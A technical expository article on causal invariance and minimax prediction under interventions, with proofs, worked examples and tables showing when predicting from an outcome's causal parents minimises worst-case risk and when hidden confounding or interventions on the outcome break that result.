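# When predicting from causal parents is worst-case optimal under interventions

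## What does it mean for a predictor to be worst-case optimal under interventions?

A statistical predictor estimates an outcome Y from other measured variables, its covariates. People usually fit it to one body of data and judge it on more data from the same source. By that test, any covariate that correlates with Y is worth using, whether it affects Y, results from Y, or shares a cause with it. But these correlations can change if someone intervenes on the covariates after the predictor is fitted and before it is used. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, give the example of an insurer who prices car policies from the number of safety features and the colour of the car. Both correlate with claims, but only the safety features affect them. A driver who installs more safety features changes both the quoted price and the real chance of a claim,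 while one who picks another colour may change only the quote.

The causal parents of Y are its direct causes among the variables in the model. A predictor that uses only the parents loses any extra predictive information in the other covariates, but it keeps its accuracy under interventions on them. Several theorems show that, over broad classes of interventions, no other predictor has a smaller worst-case error. To state this precisely, we need a model of how the data arise, a definition of intervention, a measure of error, and a set of situations over which to take the worst case. Whether the predictor is worst-case optimal depends mostly on that set.

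### Structural causal models and interventions

A structural causal model has one equation for each variable. The equation generates the variable from its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for everything the model leaves out:

Xj := fj(parents of Xj, noise)

For the outcome, much of the theory assumes that the noise simply adds on:

Y := f(parents of Y) + noise

Here f is the causal function, and := denotes assignment. The appendix of *On the Testability of Causal Models with Latent and Instrumental Variables* (2013) compares the equality sign in such equations to the assignment symbol of a programming language. We can algebraically rearrange Y = X1 + e into X1 = Y − e, but this does not imply that changing Y would change X1.

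A model with three variables is enough to show most of what matters:

X1 := m
Y := X1 + e
X2 := Y + n

The noise terms m, e and n are independent, with mean zero and variance one. X1 is a parent of Y, and X2 is a child of Y. For example, Y could be the severity of an illness, X1 an exposure that causes it, and X2 a laboratory reading that reflects it.

An intervention replaces or modifies one or more of the equations and leaves the others as they were. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, write out the main kinds. Applied to X2, they are:

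- setting a value: X2 := a, for some constant a;
- randomising: X2 := r, where r is a random draw independent of everything else in the model;
- shifting: X2 := Y + n + s, where s is a fixed amount or an independent random one.

In the laboratory, setting X2 corresponds to a machine that prints the same number for every patient, randomising it to a machine that prints random numbers, and shifting it to a machine that has drifted out of calibration. Setting and randomising remove the dependence between X2 and Y. A shift preserves it but makes it noisier if s is random. Peters and colleagues also consider interventions that rescale a variable's noise.

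None of these interventions changes the equation for Y. This assumption is restrictive, though Peters and colleagues think that one can often verify it in applications.

Every intervention yields a distribution over covariates and outcome, and a setting with its own distribution is called an environment. The model without interventions is also an environment. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) distinguishes the environments in the data from the usually much larger collection in which the predictor may have to work. For example, the data might come from ten countries, while the predictor may have to work in all the others.

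Across all these environments, the equation for Y is the same, and its noise has the same distribution and stays independent of the parents. Hence the conditional distribution of Y given its parents is also the same, which Bühlmann calls trivial to prove. A set of covariates with this property is called an invariant set. In the example, {X1} is invariant under any intervention on X1 or X2. The pair {X1, X2} is not invariant under interventions on X2, because a reading of 3 from a broken machine carries different information about the patient than a reading of 3 from a working one.

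The example has no hidden confounder, meaning an unobserved variable that influences both the covariates and the outcome. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, allow for one by writing

H := noise, X := h2(H, noise), Y := f(X) + h1(H, noise)

Because X carries information about H, the causal function f generally differs from the regression of Y on X. An intervention on X doesn't change the distribution of Y given both X and H, but it can change the distribution of Y given X alone. In the running example, the causal function and the regression both equal X1.

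### Haavelmo and autonomous equations

The idea that one equation can change while the rest hold comes from the econometrics of the 1940s. In 1943 the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo asked what a model predicts if a government decides to keep national income at a chosen level. He added an adjustable term for government spending to the equation that determines income, and kept the equations for consumption and private investment. Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, sees this step as the basis of every formalism of causal inference now in use. In 1960 Strotz and Wold recast it as "wiping out" the equation. The do-operator, the standard notation for setting a variable to a value, does the same in a causal graph by removing the arrows into that variable.

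A year after the income example, Haavelmo (1944) discussed the property at length in the chapter *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws*, calling it autonomy, a term he took from Ragnar Frisch. His example was a car. Speed tests on a flat, dry road can establish a very accurate relation between the pressure on the throttle and the car's top speed, and that relation may be all a driver needs. But it can break down as soon as any working part of the car changes, whereas the laws of friction still describe one part of the mechanism whatever happens in the others.

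In another of the chapter's examples, an interest rate above its normal level pushes prices down, and banks raise the rate whenever investment exceeds savings. Excess investment also pushes prices up, so prices and interest rates rise together in the data. A forecaster could predict one from the other as long as banks kept setting rates this way, but anyone who used the same relation to judge a new interest policy would be wrong about the direction of its effect on prices. Haavelmo called such a relation confluent because it comes from combining several equations. A confluent relation usually has less autonomy than each of those equations, and never more. The regression of Y on X1 and X2 in the running example is confluent because it combines the equation for Y with the equation for X2.

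Haavelmo defined autonomy relative to a class of structures that could conceivably arise. A relation that holds in a larger part of that class is more autonomous. Whether the relation persists in practice depends instead on which changes actually occur. The modern theory makes nearly the same distinction.

### Risk in the running example

Write t for a test environment and Eₜ for the average over its distribution. The squared-error risk of a predictor f in that environment is

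Rₜ(f) = Eₜ[(Y − f(X))²]

*Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) uses this measure for a test task from which the analyst has seen no examples. This is hard because the analyst has to choose f before knowing t.

Start with unshifted data. From X1 alone the best prediction of Y is X1 itself. The error is e, so the risk is 1.

Using both covariates gives a more accurate predictor. Given X1, the only unknown part of Y is e, and the difference X2 − X1 equals e + n, which is e plus noise of the same variance. The best guess at e is therefore half that difference. Adding it to X1 gives the predictor 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2, whose error is 0.5e − 0.5n and whose risk is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, half the risk of using the parent alone. Even the child alone, with a coefficient of 2/3, has a risk of only 2/3. On data like the training data, the causal predictor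 is therefore less accurate than either of these alternatives.

Now shift X2 by independent noise s with mean zero and variance V. The error of the two-variable predictor becomes 0.5e − 0.5n − 0.5s, and its risk rises to 0.5 + 0.25V. The predictor that uses X1 alone still has risk 1. The same arithmetic covers the other interventions:

| Intervention | Risk using X1 alone | Risk using 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2 |
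|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shift X2 by noise of variance V | 1 | 0.5 + 0.25V |
| Set X2 to the value a | 1 | 1.25 + 0.25a² |
| Randomise X2 with mean zero and variance V | 1 | 1.25 + 0.25V |
| Set, randomise or shift X1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The effect of an intervention depends on both its size and its kind. Under shifts, the two predictors have equal error at V = 2, so the two-variable predictor is still more accurate under a mild miscalibration. But even setting X2 to zero, its ordinary average, gives that predictor a larger error than dropping X2 would, because it still treats X2 as informative about Y when X2 is now constant. Interventions on X1 don't harm either predictor, since X2 still tracks Y as before.

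Kühne and colleagues note that when the noise is additive and independent of the parents, the parent predictor's risk equals the variance of that noise in every environment. This is why the column contains only ones. If the noise is not additive, the risk can differ between environments, but only because the parents take different values.

A predictor can have the same risk under every intervention without being worst-case optimal. For example, always predicting zero has a risk of exactly 2 under every intervention on X2, but predicting with X1 has a lower risk under each of them. Showing that the causal parents are worst-case optimal therefore requires more than invariance.

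In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) study the same three-variable structure, except that m and e share a variance σ² that differs between environments. The regression weights on X1 and X2 are then 1/(σ² + 1) and σ²/(σ² + 1). The weight on X2 is about 0.91 when σ² = 10 and about 0.95 when σ² = 20, while a regression on X1 alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both cases. More varied training data of this sort would make an ordinary regression put more weight on the child, X2. They observe that if test environments may set X2 to any value, the predictor X1 is the only one in the example whose largest risk stays finite.

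### Worst-case risk and the set of test distributions

Let T be the set of environments in which the predictor might have to work. The worst-case risk of f over T is

W(f) = sup over t in T of Rₜ(f)

and a minimax predictor is any f that makes W(f) as small as possible among the functions under consideration, which may be all linear functions or a much wider class. The formula has a supremum in place of a maximum because there may be no single worst environment, for instance when the shifts have no upper limit.

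Worst-case risk matters because we may not know what will happen and because the people being predicted may react. Kühne and colleagues treat the insurer's problem as a game in which the drivers respond to the published formula. Even if the insurer doesn't know what the drivers want, the worst-case risk over everything the drivers can do is an upper bound on the risk the insurer will face.

Whether a predictor is worst-case optimal, or minimax, depends on the choice of T. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) show this for linear predictors in *Anchor regression* by putting different sets into the same formula. If T contains only the training distribution, the minimax predictor is ordinary least squares, which is 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2 in the example. If T contains all interventions on variables other than Y, the minimax predictor has the causal coefficients and uses X1 alone. When T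 contains shifts of X2 with variance up to V, the worst-case risk is 1 for the parent predictor and 0.5 + 0.25V for the two-variable one. The parent predictor therefore has the lower worst-case risk of the two only when V exceeds 2, and for any positive finite V, some predictor that gives X2 a weight between 0 and 0.5 has a lower worst-case risk than either.

The choice of T is therefore a claim about which interventions can occur, and it can be wrong. Christiansen and colleagues analyze what happens when an analyst computes the minimax predictor for one set of interventions and the real ones come from another. If the assumed set contains the real one, the predictor's worst-case risk is no higher than that of the causal function. Otherwise it can be higher, even in linear models. In the running example, an analyst who assumed no shift and then met a shift of variance 10 would have a risk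 of 3, whereas using X1 alone would have given a risk of 1. Choosing T too large can also increase risk, because an analyst who drops X2 to guard against shifts that never occur has twice the necessary risk.

Christiansen and colleagues require only that the causal model reproduce the training distribution and generate the right test distributions. Its other causal implications, including the order of the variables, may be false without affecting the analysis. For this purpose, a structural causal model is a way to describe T, which can include distributions very far from the training data, such as those in which X2 equals a million.

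The step from Haavelmo's principle to a statement about risk is fairly recent. Bühlmann credits Haavelmo with the implication from causes to invariance, and his own 2015 work with Peters and Meinshausen with the reverse, which looks for sets of covariates given which the outcome behaves alike in every observed environment and uses them to draw conclusions about causes. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues used invariance to prove an optimality theorem in which T contains essentially all distributions that share the conditional distribution of Y given an invariant set. Bühlmann's lecture presents the causal parameter as the solution of a worst-case risk problem over environments that neither act directly on Y nor alter the mechanism linking it to the covariates. Haavelmo's qualification still applies, since the set of conceivable changes has to come from outside the data. In the running example, the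 mathematical question is for which sets of interventions a predictor should drop X2 entirely, and for which it should keep some weight on X2.

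## Why does predicting from the causal parents minimise worst-case risk?

The reason to drop X2 is that interventions can break its connection to Y, and any weight on X2 then only adds noise to the prediction. If T contains such interventions, then for every other predictor there is an environment in which it does no better than the parent predictor. The proofs show this formally, first without hidden confounders and then with them.

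### The theorem without hidden confounders

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues proved the result for linear predictors as their Theorem 1 and for nonlinear ones as their Theorem 4. The linear version makes three assumptions about a set of covariates C:

- Y has the same conditional distribution given C in all the training environments;
- this also holds in the test environment;
- Y is a linear function of C plus noise, and the noise is independent of C and has the same distribution in every environment.

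An analyst can test the first assumption on the training data, but not the second. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues call the second a strong assumption, though they believe nobody can prove anything nontrivial about an unseen environment without a similar one. The nonlinear version drops the third assumption.

The causal parents meet the first two assumptions as long as no intervention acts directly on Y. This doesn't require a full causal model. In Bühlmann's version, only Y needs a structural equation, and the covariates can have almost any distribution. Hidden variables may also influence the covariates, provided they don't confound Y.

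The predictor in the theorem is the regression of Y on C, fitted to the training data, with zero weight on every other covariate. No linear predictor has a smaller worst-case squared error over the class of all distributions that meet two conditions:

- Y has the same conditional distribution given C as in the training data;
- the distribution has a density with respect to one fixed product measure.

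The second condition is technical. If all the variables are continuous, it requires them to have an ordinary joint density, which excludes cases such as X2 always being zero. The proof multiplies two densities, and the condition ensures that the product stays in the class.

The class otherwise allows the parents to have any distribution and the remaining covariates to depend on the parents and the outcome in any way. In the running example, it includes the case where a laboratory machine's readings go down as the illness gets worse.

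### The proof

Let C be the parents, Z all the other covariates, and R(g, P) the squared-error risk of a predictor g when the data follow the distribution P. The parent regression is f\*(c) = E[Y | C = c]. Let g be any predictor, which may use both C and Z, and let P be any distribution in the class, with density p.

1. Build a second distribution Q with density q(c, z, y) = p(c, y) · p(z). Under Q, the parents and the outcome have the same joint distribution as under P, and so do the other covariates among themselves, but the two groups are now independent of each other.
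2. Q is also in the class, because Y has the same conditional distribution given C as before and q is a density with respect to the same product measure.
3. Fix Z at some value z. The predictor g then becomes a function of the parents alone. Under Q, fixing Z doesn't change the joint distribution of C and Y, and among functions of the parents the conditional mean f\* has the smallest squared error. This is true at every z, so it is true on average: R(g, Q) ≥ R(f\*, Q).
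4. The risk of f\* depends only on the joint distribution of C and Y, which P and Q share. Hence R(f\*, Q) = R(f\*, P).

Together these give R(g, Q) ≥ R(f\*, P). So for every distribution P in the class, there is a distribution Q in the class under which the risk of g is at least as large as the risk of f\* under P. The largest risk of g is therefore at least the largest risk of f\*, or W(g) ≥ W(f\*).

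These steps do not require g to be linear. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues state the nonlinear theorem for continuous functions. Kühne and colleagues extend it to all measurable functions, which covers any predictor usable in practice. They also assume that the worst-case risk of f\* is finite. If it were infinite, every predictor would have infinite worst-case risk, and the result would give no reason to prefer f\* to any other predictor.

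In the running example, Q describes a laboratory that mixes up its samples, so that each patient gets the reading of another patient picked at random. X2 still has variance 3, as it did before, but it is now independent of X1 and Y. The predictor a·X1 + b·X2 then has risk

1 + (1 − a)² + 3b²

which is smallest at a = 1 and b = 0. With a = b = 0.5, the best choice on unshifted data, the risk goes from 0.5 to 2. Using X1 alone gives a risk of 1 both before and after the mix-up.

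Exposure, severity and the readings from the mixed-up laboratory each have exactly the same distribution as before, so someone who checked each variable separately for drift would find nothing wrong.

The two-variable predictor does even worse than in the mix-up if the machine reports X2 := −Y + n. Its risk is then 3.5. The class contains this distribution too, but the proof doesn't use it. If the class seems implausibly large, we can therefore remove all such reversals and the result still holds, as long as the class keeps the decoupled version Q of every distribution that remains.

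### Which interventions decouple the other covariates?

To apply the theorem to a set of interventions, we need to know which of them produce Q. In the running example, randomising X2 from its old distribution is enough. If some of the other covariates cause the parents, randomising those covariates is not enough, because the parents will still depend on them. An intervention would also have to redraw the parents from their old joint distribution, independently of everything else. The equation for Y then gives the parents and outcome their old joint distribution.

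Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, pointed out that the proof requires Q to be among the test distributions. The class in the theorem always includes Q, so I wouldn't count this as a gap in the theorem.

 It becomes a real restriction when somebody applies the theorem to a narrower set of interventions.

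Koyama and Yamaguchi also showed that a weaker requirement, the controllability condition, is enough. For every environment in T, T must also contain a modified version where C has the same distribution and the other covariates add no information about Y once C is known. Those covariates may still depend on C. In a model without hidden confounders, randomising every child of Y produces such an environment, because Y then has no effects among the covariates and its more distant causes add no information once its parents are known.

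Their illustration is a classifier that names the animal in a photograph. For any picture of a dog on grass, a photographer could recreate the wind and light in a studio and shoot the same dog in front of a green screen. The dog would look the same, but the background would no longer help to identify it. If T includes such studio pictures, a classifier that uses only the animal's appearance is worst-case optimal. The classifier should also use the background if T contains only animals in their natural habitats, because the background then always helps.

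The proof works for any invariant set C, whether or not C consists of causes, so it can apply to predicting an animal's species from its appearance, which is not a cause of the species. But each set has its own class of distributions. In the running example, the empty set is invariant under interventions on X2, because severity has the same distribution whatever the machine prints. By the theorem, the worst-case optimal predictor for that set always predicts zero, with a worst-case risk of 2.

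This doesn't contradict the recommendation to use X1. The class for the empty set fixes only the distribution of Y, so it includes distributions in which exposure is unrelated to severity, and no intervention on X2 can produce those. Kühne and colleagues note that the theorem therefore can't determine which invariant set to use, and some invariant sets contain other variables besides the parents.

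### Other losses

The proof uses squared error only in step 3, where the conditional mean is the best function of the parents. Kühne and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to every loss for which the mean is the unique best prediction of a random outcome. For yes-or-no outcomes, these losses include the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome coded as 0 or 1. They also include the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. So the result applies to an insurer who predicts the probability of a claim. Koyama and Yamaguchi prove their version for a family of losses that includes squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers.

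For absolute error, the same steps go through with the conditional median in place of the conditional mean.

### Why the parent predictor may not be the only optimum

The theorem shows that f\* is a minimax predictor, but other predictors can have the same worst-case risk. W depends only on the largest risk, so we can often change a predictor where its risk is lower without increasing W.

Suppose X1 is either 0 or 1. Y is −1 or 1 with equal probability when X1 = 0, and −2 or 2 with equal probability when X1 = 1. X2 is a machine's record of the sign of Y, which is correct 90% of the time. The parent regression always predicts zero. Its risk is 1 when X1 = 0 and 4 when X1 = 1, so its worst-case risk is 4.

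Another predictor also gives zero when X1 = 1, but gives 0.8·X2 when X1 = 0. Its risk where X1 = 0 is 0.36 on the training distribution, and would be 1.8² = 3.24, still below 4, even if the machine got every sign wrong. It therefore has the same worst-case risk as the parent regression and is more accurate on the training distribution.

If the noise has the same variance everywhere, any predictor that ties with f\* in worst-case risk over the full class of interventions must agree with it almost everywhere. Over a smaller set, a different predictor can still tie. In the running example, if T contains only two environments, one with no intervention and one with X2 := 0, using X1 alone gives a risk of 1 in both. The predictor X1 + X2/3 has a risk of 2/3 in the first and 1 in the second, so it has the same worst-case risk but does better when there is no intervention.

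### One confounding-removing intervention is enough

With a hidden confounder, the regression of Y on its parents is no longer invariant. But Christiansen and colleagues prove (Proposition 3.1) that the causal function is still minimax if T contains at least one intervention that makes the covariates independent of the confounder. They call such an intervention confounding-removing.

In their model, Y := f(X) + ξ. The term ξ collects the influence of the hidden confounder H and the outcome's own noise, and has mean zero. An intervention on X can't change the distribution of ξ, but it can change how ξ relates to X. The risk of any predictor g under an intervention i splits into three terms:

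R(g, i) = Eᵢ[(f(X) − g(X))²] + E[ξ²] + 2·Eᵢ[ξ·(f(X) − g(X))]

The first term measures how far g is from the causal function f, and the second is the same for every predictor and every intervention. The last term can be negative, so a predictor can have lower risk than f if it departs from f in a way that follows ξ. This is possible only while X carries information about H.

If g is the causal function f, the first and last terms of this formula are zero, so its risk is E[ξ²] under every intervention. For any g, a confounding-removing intervention makes X independent of ξ. The last term then equals 2·E[ξ]·Eᵢ[f(X) − g(X)], which is zero because ξ has mean zero, so the risk of g is at least E[ξ²]. Every predictor therefore has a worst-case risk of at least E[ξ²], and the causal function attains this bound.

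With additive noise, the causal function f\* has the same risk, E[ξ²], in every environment, so the proof needs only one intervention under which no predictor can do better. The theorem of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues allows the noise to depend on the parents, so the risk of f\* can vary, and their proof pairs every P with its own Q.

For a numerical example, let X be years of schooling, Y income, and H a family background that raises both, all in convenient units:

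X := H + u
Y := X + H + v

Here H, u and v are independent with mean zero and variance one. The causal function is X, so another unit of schooling raises income by one unit. But people with more schooling tend to come from better-off families. The best linear guess of H is X/2, so the regression of Y on X is 1.5·X. On the training data, the regression has a risk of 1.5, compared with 2 for the causal function.

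Suppose a government now allocates schooling by lottery. If the lottery gives X a mean of zero and a variance of w, the regression's risk is 2 + 0.25w, while the causal function's risk is still 2. A lottery with the original variance of 2 raises the regression's risk to 2.5.

The same result applies when a predictor is a child of Y. Christiansen and colleagues show how to rewrite a model like the running example so that the noise e acts as the hidden confounder, since it affects Y directly and X2 through Y. The causal function is then X1. Setting or randomising X2 removes the confounding, because X1 and X2 are then both independent of e. Shifting X2 doesn't remove it, because X2 still depends on e.

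### Linear models with unbounded variation

Shifts need a different argument because they leave X with some information about H. If we add an independent amount s to schooling, so that X := H + u + s, using that information can still improve predictions. Proposition 3.2 of Christiansen and colleagues shows that in linear models this advantage disappears if the shifts can be arbitrarily large.

The causal function is the unique minimax solution among linear functions if interventions in T can make the smallest eigenvalue of E[XXᵀ] arbitrarily large. This eigenvalue is the smallest mean square of the covariates in any direction.

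The proof first bounds how far a competitive predictor can be from the causal function. Let D be the mean squared difference between f(X) and g(X) under some intervention. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last term of the risk formula is at least −2·√(D·E[ξ²]), so

R(g, i) ≥ D + E[ξ²] − 2·√(D·E[ξ²])

If the worst-case risk of g is no larger than that of f, which is E[ξ²], then D ≤ 2·√(D·E[ξ²]), so D ≤ 4·E[ξ²]. This bound holds under every intervention in T and doesn't require linearity.

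Let f and g be linear with coefficient vectors β and γ. Then D is at least the smallest eigenvalue times the squared length of β − γ. Since this eigenvalue can be arbitrarily large, D would exceed the bound unless γ = β.

In the schooling example, write the slope of a predictor as 1 + d. Under a shift of variance V its risk is

2 − 2d + (2 + V)d²

The regression, with d = 0.5, does worse than the causal function once V exceeds 2. A slope of 1.01 does better than the causal function until V exceeds 198. If V can grow without limit, every slope except 1 eventually does worse.

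The set of all shift interventions satisfies the eigenvalue condition. With several covariates, this requires random shifts, because a fixed shift, however large, moves the data along only one direction. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the running example, unbounded shifts of X2 alone leave the variance of X1 at 1, so the smallest eigenvalue stays bounded. X1 is still the unique linear minimax predictor, because any weight on X2 makes the risk unbounded and nothing confounds X1.

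The argument depends on linearity, because a linear predictor that differs from the causal function near the training data must differ from it even more at points far away. A nonlinear predictor could differ from the causal function only near the training data, where very large shifts would rarely place anyone.

### Breaking the dependence or drowning it

*Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE* (2020) gives the standard statement that the causal coefficient is minimax over all possible hard interventions on X, meaning interventions that set X to fixed values. It is easy to conclude that the result needs enormous values of X, but it doesn't. Setting X := x removes the confounding, and the risk formula becomes

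R(g, i) = (f(x) − g(x))² + E[ξ²]

If T contains this intervention for every x in some interval, however short, any minimax predictor must equal the causal function throughout that interval.

The causal function's advantage can be small. If a policy can set schooling only to values between −0.1 and 0.1, the regression has a worst-case risk of 2.0025, compared with 2 for the causal function. Someone who expects the policy to be rare might reasonably prefer the regression, which has a risk of 1.5 when the policy is not in force.

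Shifts lead to the same optimum, but they leave the dependence in place and obscure it with added variation. The table shows the lowest risk a linear predictor could achieve in the running example if it were fitted to the intervened data. V is the variance of the added shift in one column and of the randomised X2 in the other.

| V | Lowest risk after shifting X2 | Lowest risk after randomising X2 |
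|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 98 | 0.99 | 1 |

Randomisation makes X2 useless for prediction for every V, including V = 0, where X2 is a constant. After a shift, the lowest possible risk is 1 − 1/(2 + V), which approaches the parent predictor's risk of 1 as V grows but stays below it for any finite V.

Kühne and colleagues prove that the gap between the parent predictor and the best predictor for each environment only has to approach zero. In the running example, their Proposition 6 requires a sequence of interventions that shrink this gap to zero while keeping the distribution of X1 fixed. If all the noise is Gaussian, unlimited shifts of X2 provide such a sequence, and predicting from X1 is then minimax among nonlinear predictors as well. If V has an upper limit and T contains only shifts, the gap does not shrink to zero and the result no longer applies.

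## Which conditions does the theorem need, and what happens when each fails?

The theorem fails if V has an upper limit, because T then contains too few interventions. T can also contain interventions that the proofs rule out, such as a change to the equation for Y or a shift in the distribution of a hidden confounder. With hidden confounding, "predicting from the parents" is also ambiguous, because the regression of Y on its parents differs from the causal function. The guarantee covers only the causal function. In some of these cases, ordinary regression has a smaller error than the causal function under every intervention in T.

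### Interventions on the outcome

Suppose a new strain of the illness makes every patient sicker by an amount d, whatever their exposure. The outcome equation in the running example becomes Y := X1 + e + d. The predictor X1 does not change with the strain, so its error is e + d and its risk is 1 + d². But the laboratory reading X2 rises with severity, so using it as the prediction gives an error of −n and a risk of 1 for every d.

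When these shifts have no limit, X2 is the only linear minimax predictor. The error of a·X1 + b·X2 contains the term (1 − b)d, so its worst-case risk is infinite unless b = 1. When b = 1, the risk is 1 + a², which is smallest at a = 0.

Regressing Y on X2 gives a slope of 2/3 rather than this predictor's slope of 1, because regression pulls each prediction towards the average severity in the training data. The regression's risk is 2/3 + d²/9. To get a slope of 1, an analyst has to start from the equation for X2, which describes how the machine responds to severity and is the same for both strains.

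*Learning Invariant Representations under General Interventions on the Response* (Du and Xiang, 2022) considers three ways to intervene on the outcome in a linear model: shifting it, changing the variance of its noise, and changing the coefficients on its parents. In the running example, these interventions give the following risks.

| Change to the equation for Y | Risk using X1 | Risk using 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2 | Risk using X2 |
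|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Shift by d | 1 + d² | 0.5 + 0.25d² | 1 |
| Noise variance σ² | σ² | 0.25 + 0.25σ² | 1 |
| Coefficient c on X1 | 1 + (c − 1)² | 0.5 + 0.25(c − 1)² | 1 |

The ordinary regression on both covariates has lower risk than the parent predictor in every row, except when the noise variance is below 1/3. So if the only possible interventions are shifts of Y or changes to its coefficient, there is no reason to drop X2.

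The set {X2} is not an invariant set here, because the distribution of Y given X2 changes with d. Patients with a reading of 3 tend to be sicker when the more severe strain is going round. But the distribution of the error Y − X2 stays the same. *Boosted Control Functions* (Gnecco, Peters and colleagues, 2023) defines an invariant function as one whose error distribution stays the same in this way.

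For yes-or-no outcomes, even an accurate child variable may not give a fixed predictor that works everywhere. For example, if a diagnostic test is right 90% of the time for both sick and healthy people, a positive result means a 50% chance of disease when 10% of people have it, and a 90% chance when half do. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) points out that an old model can still predict symptoms from the disease when only the disease's prevalence changes. To predict the disease from symptoms, a doctor needs to know the new prevalence.

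Using a child of the outcome also requires that the covariates include one. Du and Xiang treat this as a necessary condition, since no other covariate responds when the outcome equation changes arbitrarily. The condition often fails in practice. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) report in *When Shift Happens* that in 11 of 16 common benchmark datasets, the covariates cause the outcome and not the other way round.

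When Y does have a child, unlabelled data from the test environment can help. In an example from Du and Xiang, X1 and X2 are both parents and X3 is a child:

Y := c·X1 + X2 + noise
X3 := Y + X1 + noise

The coefficient c differs between environments, and all the other terms are independent with variance one. The best predictor of Y from all three covariates puts weight (c − 1)/2 on X1 and 1/2 on each of the others. Regressing X3 on X1 and X2 in the test environment requires no outcomes from there, although estimating c directly would. The regression's fitted value is (1 + c)·X1 + X2. Halving this value, subtracting X1 and adding half of X3 gives the best predictor for every c.

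This predictor has a risk of 0.5 in every environment, while a parent predictor trained at c = 1 would have a risk of 5 at c = 3. The first predictor relies on a relation that holds only if the equation for X3 and the variance of the outcome's noise stay fixed, though Du and Xiang find a similar relation for the regression of Y on its parents.

How plausible it is that nobody intervenes on the outcome depends on why the environments differ. In an example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, an analyst predicts a city's economic output from its pollution. If the periods differ because output itself rose or fell, they think it would be a mistake to guard against shifts in pollution. Reddy and colleagues mention predicting whether a household in the United States receives food stamps. Each state has its own eligibility rules, so identical households in different states can have different outcomes.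 This is an intervention on Y, and no choice of household covariates removes it. The condition is more credible where the outcome follows from biology or physics and people can only change the inputs.

### The regression on the parents is not the causal function

Rothenhäusler and colleagues use the following model:

X := A + H + noise
Y := X + 2H + noise

A is an observed variable from outside the system and H is a hidden confounder. The terms on the right other than X are independent, with mean zero and variance one. X is the only observed parent of Y, with a causal coefficient of 1.

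Regressing Y on X gives a slope of 5/3. X has variance 3, of which H contributes 1, so the best linear prediction of H from X is X/3. The term 2H therefore adds 2/3 to the slope.

On the training data the regression is more accurate, with a risk of about 3.7 against 5 for the causal function. Now replace A with a fixed value t, which shifts X. The regression's risk is

29/9 + (4/9)t²

and the causal function's risk is still 5. The two are equal at t = 2. At t = 10 the regression has a risk of about 47.7.

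The analyst correctly identified X as the only observed cause of Y and regressed Y on X alone, but the regression's worst-case risk is still infinite if t can be arbitrarily large. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) distinguishes the causal predictor from the ordinary regression by defining it as E[Y | do(C = c)], the average outcome when an intervention sets the parents to c. Without unmeasured confounding, this equals the ordinary regression, E[Y | C = c]. The theorem of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues doesn't apply to the regression here because {X} is not an invariant set. In the training data, X = 10 suggests a high H, but it doesn't after a shift of 10.

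The causal function also has a weaker claim to optimality when there is a confounder. Gnecco and colleagues show that it is always invariant under shifts that come from an outside variable, but that other invariant functions can be more accurate. Here is a version of one of their examples, with independent terms of variance one:

X1 := Z + v1
X2 := Z + v2
Y := X1 + v1 + w

Only the distribution of Z changes between environments. The causal function is X1. Its error is v1 + w, so its risk is 2. But the difference X1 − X2 equals v1 − v2, which doesn't depend on Z and helps predict v1. Adding half of this difference to X1 gives 1.5·X1 − 0.5·X2, whose risk is 1.5 in every environment.

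Gnecco and colleagues call the general form of this predictor the boosted control function and prove that it is worst-case optimal under such shifts. The predictor equals the causal function when the outside variables can shift the covariates in every direction. In the example, these variables shift X1 and X2 only by equal amounts. If X1 alone could shift by s, the boosted predictor's risk would rise to 1.5 + 0.25s², and with no limit on s, the only safe choice would be X1.

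Some interventions on X make the confounding stronger. In the schooling example, a government might hand out years of schooling according to family background. Christiansen and colleagues analyse this kind of intervention in a model where σ is the standard deviation of H:

X := A + H/σ + noise
Y := X + H/σ + noise

Whatever σ is, H/σ has variance one, so A, X and Y have the same distribution in the training data. Now let the intervention be X := H. With unit noise variance, a predictor with slope 1 + d has risk

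1 + (1 − dσ)²

The causal function has d = 0 and a risk of 2. The best slope is 1 + 1/σ, with a risk of 1, so for any particular σ the causal function is not minimax. But the training data contain no information about σ, and a slope of 1.5 has a risk of 1 if σ = 2 and 82 if σ = 20. Christiansen and colleagues prove that every slope other than the causal one can do arbitrarily badly in some model that fits the training data equally well. The causal function is therefore a sensible choice even though the minimax theorem doesn't apply.

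### Shifts in the hidden confounder

The proof for hidden confounders relies on the causal function's error having the same distribution in every environment. That error includes the influence of H, so if H shifts, the error shifts too.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate this by letting A act on H instead of X:

H := A + noise
X := H + noise
Y := X + 2H + noise

In the test environment, a fixed value t takes the place of A. The causal coefficient is still 1, and we can suppose that an oracle has told us so. The error of the causal function is then 2H plus noise, and its risk is 5 + 4t². For a predictor with slope 1 + d the risk is

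(2 − d)²(t² + 1) + d² + 1

The table gives this risk for the methods they compare, and for a slope of 3.

| Predictor | Slope | t = 0 | t = 2 | t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal function | 1 | 5 | 21 | 405 |
| Regression after removing the linear effect of A | 2 | 3 | 7 | 103 |
| Ordinary regression | 2.33 | 3.2 | 5 | 47.7 |
| Anchor regression, tuning parameter 5 | 2.71 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 12.2 |
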